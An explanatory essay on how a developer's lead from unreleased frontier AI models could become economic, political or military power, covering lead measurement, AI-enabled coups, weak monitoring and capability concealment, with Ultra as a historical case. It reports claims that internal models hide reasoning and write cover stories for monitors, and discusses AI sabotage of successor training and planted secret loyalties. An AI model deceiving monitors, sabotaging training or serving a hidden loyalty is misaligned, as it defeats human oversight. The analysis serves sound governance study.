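# How an AI developer could turn an unreleased lead in AI into economic, political or military power

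## Unreleased models and the lead they give

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, train them and use new models internally before customers can buy them. Staff use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Some models may never go on sale. While a model is unreleased, its developer can do things that the public cannot do with the products available.

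That head start might give a developer more than a better product. The developer, or the few people who run it, could try to turn it into economic, political or military power. Economic power is enough control over money, property or supply to make others accept one's terms. Political power is the ability to decide or influence what governments do and who runs them. Military power is the ability to defeat or deter others by force, including cyberattacks. A channel is a way of turning the head start into one of these kinds of power, such as trading on financial markets or selling to armed forces. How much power a channel can yield depends on the size of the lead and on who else has the same capability.

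### What counts as a lead

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, for research, engineering or any other work. Some definitions are narrower. A common one covers only systems that a company makes available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead covers any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This definition suits questions about accidents, since a released model with access to the training pipeline can do damage there. For questions about power, the most important models are the unreleased ones, which the developer can use and the general public cannot.

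Limited release is a step between internal use and a public launch, in which a developer gives chosen outside partners access to a model. The developer loses its lead over those partners but keeps its full lead over everyone else.

The unreleased lead is the gap between what a developer's best internal model can do and what anyone outside can get from any available model, including a rival's. If a developer withholds a model for six months and a rival starts selling an equally good one in the third month, the lead ends then, even if the developer's own products are still far behind its internal model.

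A developer's lead over rival developers, which compares one company's internal model with another's, is probably much smaller. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). So a developer can be well ahead of every bank, ministry and newspaper while two or three competitors have models nearly as good and could try the same things with them.

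### Months and multiples

One way to measure a lead is to count the months a developer uses a model internally before outsiders can get an equal one. Anthropic's Mythos model is an example. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

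The lead can also be measured in capability, since its length in months shows little about how much more the internal model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months and the internal model is $g$ months ahead, its horizon is $2^{g/d}$ times as long as the released model's. With a six-month lead and a doubling every four months, that is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. In January 2026 METR estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days, which would make the ratio for a six-month lead (about 182 days) $2^{182/89}$, or about 4.1.

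| Gap | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| Four months | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |

Suppose the best public model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. A model six months ahead would complete half of the tasks that take 28 hours, or 41 hours at the faster rate. These tasks are well defined and easy to mark, unlike most of the work of winning a market or an election, so completing tasks 2.8 times as long doesn't mean the model is 2.8 times as clever, fast or profitable.

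The calculation also assumes that an internal model is equally far ahead of public models at everything. That may be wrong, because a developer that wants a model for AI research has little reason to improve its ability to make slides. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who tested public models for METR, also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

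The six-month figure is also an assumption. The best outside evidence on an actual gap is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists the unreleased models that METR learned of by codename. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, Model 2 was between three and a little over four months old. An outsider cannot tell from the codenames alone whether any of these models became Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released four days later.

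METR found that scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a six-month gap between unreleased and public models holds as much progress as eleven months did before (nine to seventeen, across the interval). Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that someone who looks only at public models can still claim the pace never changed apart from a jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out.

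The 1.9 figure is uncertain. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

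There is no agreed unit for measuring the gap between unreleased and public models. On 30 November OpenAI proposed tying industry-wide capability limits to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Charnock and colleagues would have developers report how their internal models differ from their public ones, with benchmark scores, at each major update or every 90 days. They also propose reporting the share of a company's computing used to run internal models. A model can do far more when it has more computing power for reasoning, so a developer could get better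 results than its customers even from the model it sells them.

### The argument over withholding models

On 24 November 2026 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their newest internal models can safely go on sale. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and Mills names none of them. Several of its most striking claims have no other basis in the article:

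- Both companies hold unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they sell.
- Those models have proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.
- The most advanced of them sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a cover story for the people and programs that monitor it.
- Some staff fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

On-the-record evidence supports part of this. McCandlish confirmed that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, and METR's estimate of the pace rose when it counted them, so the existence of stronger models inside Anthropic is not in serious doubt. Developers have also used mathematical proofs to show some of what such models can do, and unreleased models took part in the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. But the description "far more powerful" is a judgement by unnamed people whose evidence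 readers cannot check, and Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking it against METR's work.

The same sources described a debate, inside both companies and among researchers elsewhere, over whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use only. Some would stop training new ones. Others see a middle course in which the companies keep the models but offer outsiders products built on them, for business, science or mathematics. If a developer releases its models late, the public stays some months behind, but if it stops releasing them, the public falls further behind with each new internal model until another developer sells an equivalent.

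"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company is responsible for its own use of models as well as for what it releases. The research literature supports Anthropic's claim. An internal model may work close to the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to the systems that train its successor, and it could corrupt that training if it had aims of its own. Thieves could also steal the model, and insiders could misuse it with nobody outside the company watching. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

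### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published six days after the Axios report, sets out principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Headlines described several of those steps as a single "delay", but some of them widen the gap between internal and public models and others narrow it.

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. This doesn't change the current gap between the models its staff can use and those the public can use, because the next model does not exist yet. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. The pause widens the gap for as long as staff can use the unreleased models. Anthropic held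 back full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, which narrows the gap. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage on the release pause and the internal limit. Amodei called such delays "costly".

The stated reasons for delaying pretraining were the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said the delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)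 adds that more than 100 further employees were moving to this work from the teams that build the models.

Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the pause because, as Tech Trenches points out, only the company's own documents confirm both the original date and the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. A false statement there carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that the schedule changed in some way. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted on 3 December that the current models remain available to customers.

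### A waiting period, or compulsory release

Amodei's essay also proposes a law that would make developers wait after training a significantly more powerful model, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. The law is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for research on alignment, security and safety. The company decides which research is exempt.

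The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded on 2 December in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). He accepts the waiting period but adds that the model must be publicly available throughout it, so no developer could use a model to build its successor until the public had had it for at least 90 days. Developers could take the time they needed to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research.

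Patel expects the gap to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help build the next one, such as classifiers, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies, legal work, and training for office tasks. Releases may also provoke governments if each one threatens more jobs. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first has less to gain from release, because it will care less about this year's sales. Patel's argument rests on incentives, and the record so far is mixed, since Anthropic kept launching models through the autumn.

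Patel argues that if the best models are too dangerous to release, they are also too dangerous to use in building their successors. Patel's reasoning is that a company whose monitors cannot catch a user building a bioweapon should not trust them to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model. This is persuasive when the danger is models acting on their own, but weaker when the danger is people misusing them. Anthropic paused general release because of its misuse classifiers. The public contains far more determined attackers than a company's staff does, so a model could be safe enough for a few hundred supervised engineers to use but not for millions of people outside the company.

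Both rules cover only the use of an unreleased model to build better ones. Under Amodei's rule, a developer could keep a model internal indefinitely once the wait was over. Under Patel's, a developer that never released a model could not build on it, but could still use it to trade, invent or advise its own executives. Amodei does want mandatory risk assessments to cover models in internal use, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. He also wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers. Anthropic has given some evaluators access, but on 3 December thezvi wrote that the laboratories were not giving them full employee-like access.

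## The argument that a hidden lead can become lasting power

The worry about the uses that Amodei's and Patel's rules leave open rests on an argument with four premises:

1. One developer gains a large lead, and outsiders do not know how large it is.
2. A few insiders can direct the capability at goals other than research.
3. Those insiders gain something, such as money, political office or control of weapons, before rivals catch up.
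4. What they gain outlasts the lead.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 6% chance ($0.5^4$). Most of the reasoning behind the premises comes from two April 2025 reports, though neither presents it in this form.

### The two reports

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, begins with the commercial reasons for keeping a model internal. The most valuable workers a developer could automate are its own AI researchers. Automating them could extend the developer's lead, while selling the model would give competitors the same advantage.

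Stix and colleagues then describe how power could build up unnoticed. If AI speeds up AI research through better software alone, the developer doesn't need the extra chips and data centres that outsiders have so far used to track progress. The company could then send a very large AI workforce into any industry it chose, faster than regulators could investigate and without employees who might strike. This could end in private control of a government, either because officials come to depend on the company's systems without anyone planning it, or because an executive and a few trusted researchers use the model to stage a coup.

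Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, ask how a small group, or even one person, could seize a state. They name three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty: AI systems replace the people in an institution and openly obey its leader, who no longer needs soldiers, officials or employees who might refuse.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve the institution that uses them but work for someone else, most likely an executive at the developer. They could pass this loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
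- Exclusive access: a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else for tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

The first two factors matter most once armies and governments have given AI systems important jobs. Exclusive access doesn't depend on that, so it is the one an unreleased lead can produce directly. It also worsens the other two, since an executive with the best research model could use it to plant loyalties that outsiders' weaker models can't detect. All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues described such AI as far beyond existing systems.

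### A large lead of unknown size

The obvious objection to the first premise is that rivals are close behind. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that first place has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

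Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points. Its earlier estimate put the lag at three months and seven points, so open models have not been catching up. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If an unreleased model is six months ahead of everything on sale and the open-weight lag holds, anyone could download an equally capable model after about ten months.

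Davidson and colleagues list further reasons why a lead might shrink. Only four groups had trained models at near-frontier cost before 2020, but more than 20 have done so since. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. Thieves may steal the best models, and rising profits may draw in more companies. Davidson and colleagues still expect fewer frontier developers in future, because training costs are rising, AI may speed up its own development, and governments may merge projects for security reasons.

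Epoch's figures describe released models, so they provide little information about the models a developer holds back. A rival can take first place by a single point while the former leader's staff already use a better model. But the rival has unreleased models too, so the figures are still strong evidence against a large, long lead over other top developers.

The premise also requires that outsiders don't know the size of the lead. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. Participants also saw pressures the other way, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Those pressures make it hard to hide that a strong model exists, but do less to reveal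 how strong it is.

Extra computing power makes a model's strength harder to judge. In Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026), James Tillman writes that early reasoning models improved with more computing only up to the most they had used on a task in training. Some newer models keep improving far past that point, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero did when it ran more than the 1,600 simulations per move used in training. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects larger gains in mathematics and hacking, where a model can check its progress.

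Outsiders mostly can't see this property, because they don't know how much computing the developer used per task in training. A developer could therefore get results from a model that its published test scores don't predict. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours for its machine-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Few customers could afford to test what a model can do at that scale.

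### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Recursive self-improvement, or a research loop, would strengthen the first premise even if rivals stayed the same amount of time behind, because the leading developer would make more progress in that time.

Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic. At that pace, nine times the recent one, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Stix and colleagues give a milder example in which algorithms become nine times as efficient each year, up from three times. A year's progress at the old rate would then take six months, since $9^{0.5} = 3$.

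In both cases a rival still arrives the same number of months later, unless something stops it from speeding up in the same way. But in a May 2026 document that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic suggested that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". For example, a developer with more computing power might keep widening the gap because it could run more automated researchers and more of their experiments.

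Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation. Pistillo and colleagues collect the figures that developers have published about their own work. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the code that the company merges. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI "leads" a task when agents do most of it after a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. The best outside check on these figures is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has run at about 1.9 times its earlier pace.

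These figures measure how much work agents do, not research progress, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that the link between the two is uncertain. People still choose the research directions and approve the most important decisions. Anthropic has also reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering, shows why those remaining human steps matter. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process speeds up by

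$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes about 5.3 times as fast overall. Even if the automated part took no time, research could go at most ten times as fast. Automating half of the remaining tenth would raise that limit to 20 times, which gives developers a strong reason to hand the last human decisions over to AI.

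Faster progress could also come from new training methods, without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, long before AI led any noticeable share of research. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful answers. Up to July 2026, leaders held the top spot only briefly, with no sign of an advantage compounding for one company. This is only weak evidence against a loop that Amodei dates to the same summer, especially if the leader is holding models back. AI is probably speeding up AI research at the leading developers, but there is little sign yet that this is helping one of them pull away from the others.

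### A few people in control

One objection to the second premise is that other people inside the company can resist. A board can dismiss its chief executive, and employees can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Models can also decline requests. Davidson and colleagues treat people's reluctance to follow unethical orders as one of the main historical checks on power.

They doubt that these checks would hold inside an AI developer. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the best model, on the grounds that this saves time or reduces legal risk, and employees would struggle to prevent it. Senior people can also steer computing power to their own projects. Stix and colleagues write that the whole company, selected teams or only a handful of leaders might have access to an internal model. Access for only a handful of leaders comes with the least oversight. Replacing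 employees with AI agents would further reduce the number of people who could object.

Model refusals may not help much either. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with requests the public version would refuse. Even an ordinary model has no obvious reason to refuse to analyse a company, design a product or draft a letter to a senator. Davidson and colleagues imagine a developer whose engineers want an internal system to follow ethical rules as well as the law. Management overrules them, arguing that this would harm productivity, so the system obeys any legal instruction.

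Existing automated monitors look for harmful or unwanted behaviour by AI agents, so they might not flag an agent that faithfully carried out an executive's instructions. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity and leave the rest to these monitors. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but he doesn't describe their job as watching what executives do with the models.

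The strength of the internal checks depends on what the insiders want. A board may be happy to use an unreleased model for the company's profit. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the examples of studying detailed data on users' behaviour to keep them engaged and planning business strategy from private information. A plan to enrich one executive, or to break the law, would meet much more resistance.

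Building a secret loyalty into an AI is harder still. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that an AI company gets exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in development to get it. But planting a secret loyalty is risky, because someone could find it years later by running a new test on stored weights, and the training data leaves records. Military equipment would also run on many specialised systems that contractors check, so one loyal model would not control an army. Davidson thought that executives might conclude they would probably be caught, at least until AI became much more capable. It therefore seems harder for a company to use its lead to stage a coup than to make money.

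### Gains before rivals catch up

A faster model does not make everything else faster. Factories take years to build, chip orders take months to fill, and courts, procurement offices and elections follow their own schedules. This is a problem for the argument because the research loop doesn't shorten these delays. Even if the loop fits three years of progress into a four-month lead, the lead still lasts only four months.

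Proponents reply that a developer would have an enormous amount of labour to use in those months. Davidson and colleagues estimate this labour from the computing power the largest AI company might own by 2030. They assume about $10^8$ advanced chips, each doing $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second and in use 40% of the time, which gives roughly $10^{23}$ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers around the clock.

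A range that wide is more useful as an argument than as a forecast. Using the lead for trading or lobbying also takes computing power that the company needs for research and for customers. A developer that believes in the research loop has a good reason to postpone other uses, because waiting could make its eventual gains larger. But if it waits too long, its rivals will have caught up.

A developer could raise money within a short lead even if its products take longer to arrive. Davidson and colleagues concede that revenue from automation would begin well below its potential, because the economy takes time to adopt new tools, but they point out that investors could pay in advance for revenue they expect later. Physical power would take longer to gain, because robots that match people at all physical tasks would need significant technical progress and would then have to be manufactured.

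### Gains that outlast the lead

Market share and influence tend to fade once the advantage behind them is gone. Customers can switch to an equal product, software companies repair flaws, and voters can change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentrated power is not automatically permanent, so anyone making the argument has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

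Recent events show that one of those ways, state action, can be quick. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos forced the company to disable the model for all users for two weeks. On the Friday in late June when the government told Anthropic it would relax the controls, OpenAI announced that it was withholding the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both measures constrained powerful companies, but they restricted the public's access, and a request not to release a model doesn't by itself stop the developer from using it. A government trying to contain a model's risks can therefore widen the developer's unreleased lead.

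The simplest of three replies to the objection that a lead decays is that some gains outlast the lead. Money, land, chips and shares are still worth something after a rival catches up. This is enough for lasting wealth, but a rich company still has to obey courts and pay taxes.

A developer could also use its gains to extend its lead. Davidson and colleagues suggest it might buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors, or sabotage their training runs. They think sabotage is more likely if a government supports it or if the AI is good enough to leave no trace.

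The third reply is that a company could grow until the state depends on it. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their main analysis. The company would have to keep a monopoly and grow faster than the rest of the country. Suppose it starts with 1% of national output and doubles each year relative to the rest of the economy. It would need about 6.6 years to match the rest of the economy, because $2^{6.6} \approx 99$. If it grew by half each year in relative terms, it would need more than 11 years. Both periods are far longer than the median time in first place, which is seven weeks.

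To make their power permanent, coup leaders would probably need to take a further step, such as deploying AI systems that preserve their goals indefinitely and replace the human allies, soldiers and successors who have ended past regimes. Davidson and colleagues think this could work if the leaders dominated the whole world. If the leaders held only one country, other states could still intervene unless treaties prevented it.

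### What a channel has to establish

The evidence supports the claim that AI developers' unreleased models are ahead of the public ones, but a large lead over rival developers is still mostly a prediction. A way of turning a lead into power is therefore more plausible if it works against people who have only public models, such as traders, officials or voters, than if it requires beating another frontier company.

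The other three premises must still hold for each channel separately. The second depends on whose cooperation the plan needs and whether the company's board would approve it. The third holds only if the channel produces its gains before the lead ends, even with any wait for factories, regulators or elections. The fourth requires that something valuable remain once a rival sells an equal model.

Using a model can also undermine the first premise. If competitors learn what is possible from a string of unusual profits or discoveries, they may look harder for the same methods, and governments may start asking questions.

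## Using a capability without revealing it

How soon rivals and governments notice that a developer is using an unreleased model depends on what the developer manages to hide. Concealment means keeping outsiders from learning at least one of three things:

- The capability: what the model can do, or that such a model exists.
- The actor: who is responsible.
- The act: that anything happened at all.

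In a covert action, the US government hides its own role, though the results may be in plain view, while in a clandestine operation it hides the operation itself. Some military operations are both. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) sets out both definitions for Congress. Hiding a capability is different from hiding a role or an operation. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long study what they call "clandestine capabilities", which the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective.

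| Example | Capability | Actor | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a proof that its model found | Open | Open | Open |
| Anonymous hackers shut down a factory | Partly open | Hidden | Open |
| A fund reports unusually high profits | Unclear | Open | Open |
| A spy copies files and leaves no trace | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Even a published proof shows only the minimum a model can do. It may not show how much computing the proof took, or what else the model could solve. A developer can also announce a capability without releasing the model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition months before anyone outside the company could expect to use it.

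### Ordinary trade secrecy

Most companies keep secrets, but most of those secrets don't hide what the company can do. US federal law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A chip maker can hide its manufacturing process while advertising exactly how fast its chips run, so customers can decide whether to buy without knowing how the chips are made.

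Concealing a capability keeps people from responding to it. For example, a bidder might withdraw from an auction if it knew a competitor could predict its offer.

Delaney and Acharya describe Google's internal coding assistant as trained on the company's own data. The assistant is an ordinary trade secret, because the public knows that it exists and roughly what it is for. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are harder to classify, because a redaction can have a sound commercial reason and also conceal the size of a company's lead.

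### How the Allies used Ultra

British codebreaking in the Second World War is a historical example of using a capability without revealing it. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages that German forces had encrypted with the Enigma machine. Ultra was the codename for intelligence from this and other important enemy ciphers. If the Germans had realised that their messages were being read, they could have changed their ciphers and cut off this intelligence.

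*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), a lecture by the official historian of British wartime intelligence, describes how the navy used decrypts to steer convoys around German submarines. Submarines sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941 and 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. Hinsley cites an estimate that the decrypts saved about 350 ships.

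Steering a convoy away from danger is easier to hide than sinking an enemy ship, because a submarine crew that finds an empty sea can't tell whether a convoy has avoided them. In late 1941 the British used decrypts to sink a growing share of the supply ships that sailed for General Rommel's army in North Africa, up to half of them at one stage. If British forces kept finding ships with no visible means of locating them, the Germans might suspect that their ciphers had been broken.

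Commanders therefore needed a plausible second source. Under British regulations that the US War Department (1943) accepted in June 1943, they could not attack a specific target known from Ultra unless they had also sent suitable air or land reconnaissance. The enemy could then attribute the loss to the reconnaissance. Commanders also had to turn Ultra into ordinary orders before passing it down, leaving out the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation. Pilots could learn only details that might have come from another source.

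A cover story could stop working once the enemy recognized it. According to guidance in the archives of the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA, officers had been attributing information from messages intercepted in the field to a "reliable source", until it became evident that the enemy knew what the phrase meant. The guidance told them to name reconnaissance instead. For example, if an intercept showed that the enemy had postponed an attack by two hours, the commander might tell his troops that reconnaissance had seen enemy forces gathering, and to prepare for an attack within three hours.

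### What the secret cost

Secrecy made Ultra less useful. The War Department's rules normally limited it to generals commanding armies and air forces, their personal representatives and two senior staff officers each. Everyone below them had to fight with vaguer information. The rules also did not allow commanders to risk the source for a "momentary tactical advantage", since losing it would affect every front.

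Protecting Ultra messages also delayed them. A postwar US Army report in the NSA's records describes headquarters that had to share one delivery unit and sometimes received Ultra only once a day. In some cases the delays may have kept commanders from using it at all. Army headquarters also had to use a cipher that was more secure but much more laborious, while staff using machines could handle at least three times as many messages. This requirement dated from the North African campaign, when the enemy might have overrun a headquarters, and it remained after that danger had mostly passed.

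Hinsley says that the British read many German messages during the campaigns in Norway and France in 1940, but at first lacked the secure procedures and expertise to make practical use of them.

The Allies handled decrypts carefully but could still act on them quickly. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Churchill learned from a decrypt that two tankers were carrying aircraft fuel to Africa and sent a telegram about them. British forces sank both within 24 hours.

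The secret also outlasted the war by almost three decades. Historians and generals described the battles that Ultra helped to win without being able to mention it, so the public knew what the Allies had done but not that Ultra had helped. People accepted other explanations because the Allies did have better radar, more aircraft and more ships. A large company could similarly attribute its results to talented staff, money or AI tools that anyone can buy.

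### The Coventry story

The best-known story about the harm Britain accepted to protect Ultra is probably false. In that story, Churchill knew German bombers would attack Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 and left the city undefended to protect the secret.

F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer, started the story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect Ultra. In the 1974 book that revealed Ultra to the public, he wrote from memory that a decrypt had named Coventry at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid and that he had telephoned Downing Street. Two other writers soon published their own versions. *Myth* (McIver, 2002) shows that the accounts contradict each other. In one, Churchill had two days' warning, and in another, the news reached him through a different man.

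In McIver's account, the Air Ministry decoded a message on 11 November about a large raid called "Moonlight Sonata", with four targets. Officials concluded that the targets were in southern England, probably including London. Early on 12 November, another decrypt pointed to a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but nothing in it linked that raid to Moonlight Sonata, and nobody made the link. R. V. Jones, a government scientist who received the decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham, said that the afternoon message did not exist.

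Churchill's movements that day also count against the story. His private secretary John Colville recalled that Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the German signals. He turned the car around because he thought London was the target, then waited on the Air Ministry roof for bombers that never came.

McIver wrote for a society that honours Churchill, so readers might want other support. McIver lists four historians who rejected the story, and Strange History (2015) points to a detailed article against it that N. E. Evans published in 1976. A journalist in The Week's *History detective* also concluded that the story was untrue, even though senior intelligence people had told it to him as fact. The British may well have had enough information to guess that Coventry was in danger, but failing to connect two messages would not mean that they chose to let the city burn.

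### Why use puts a secret at risk

Using a cracked code, a spy or a new weapon usually risks exposing the secret, so it may be worth saving for a more important occasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this argument in *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979), and *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) later applied it to hacking.

In their model, the stakes change from year to year, and the owner uses the secret only when they reach some threshold. The value of the secret is

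$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P - S)}.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and $G$ is the average gain when they do. $P$ is the chance that the capability stays secret through a year in which the owner doesn't use it, and $S$ is the same chance for a year in which the owner does. The discount rate $w$ accounts for a gain next year being worth less than one today.

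Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with $w = 0.9$ and $P = 0.8$. If using the secret adds no risk, so that $S$ is also 0.8, the owner should use it every year, and it is worth 12.5. If use nearly always exposes it, with $S = 0.1$, the owner should wait for stakes of 3 or more, and the secret is worth only about 4.3, roughly a third as much. If $S$ is still 0.1 but the possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for stakes of 16 or more, which occur in only a third of years.

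Unlike Ultra, an unreleased AI lead expires within months whatever the developer does, because rivals catch up. This corresponds to a low $P$ in the model, and when $P$ is very low, the best policy is to use the secret at once, even for small gains. Exposure is also less destructive. The Germans could have made Ultra worthless by changing their ciphers, but people who find out about a developer's AI system can't switch it off. They can only respond by copying it, or by investigating or boycotting the developer. A developer is therefore likely to be less patient than the Allies were, and to take more risks with the secret.

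### Four questions for any channel

A channel's chances of staying hidden depend on four questions.

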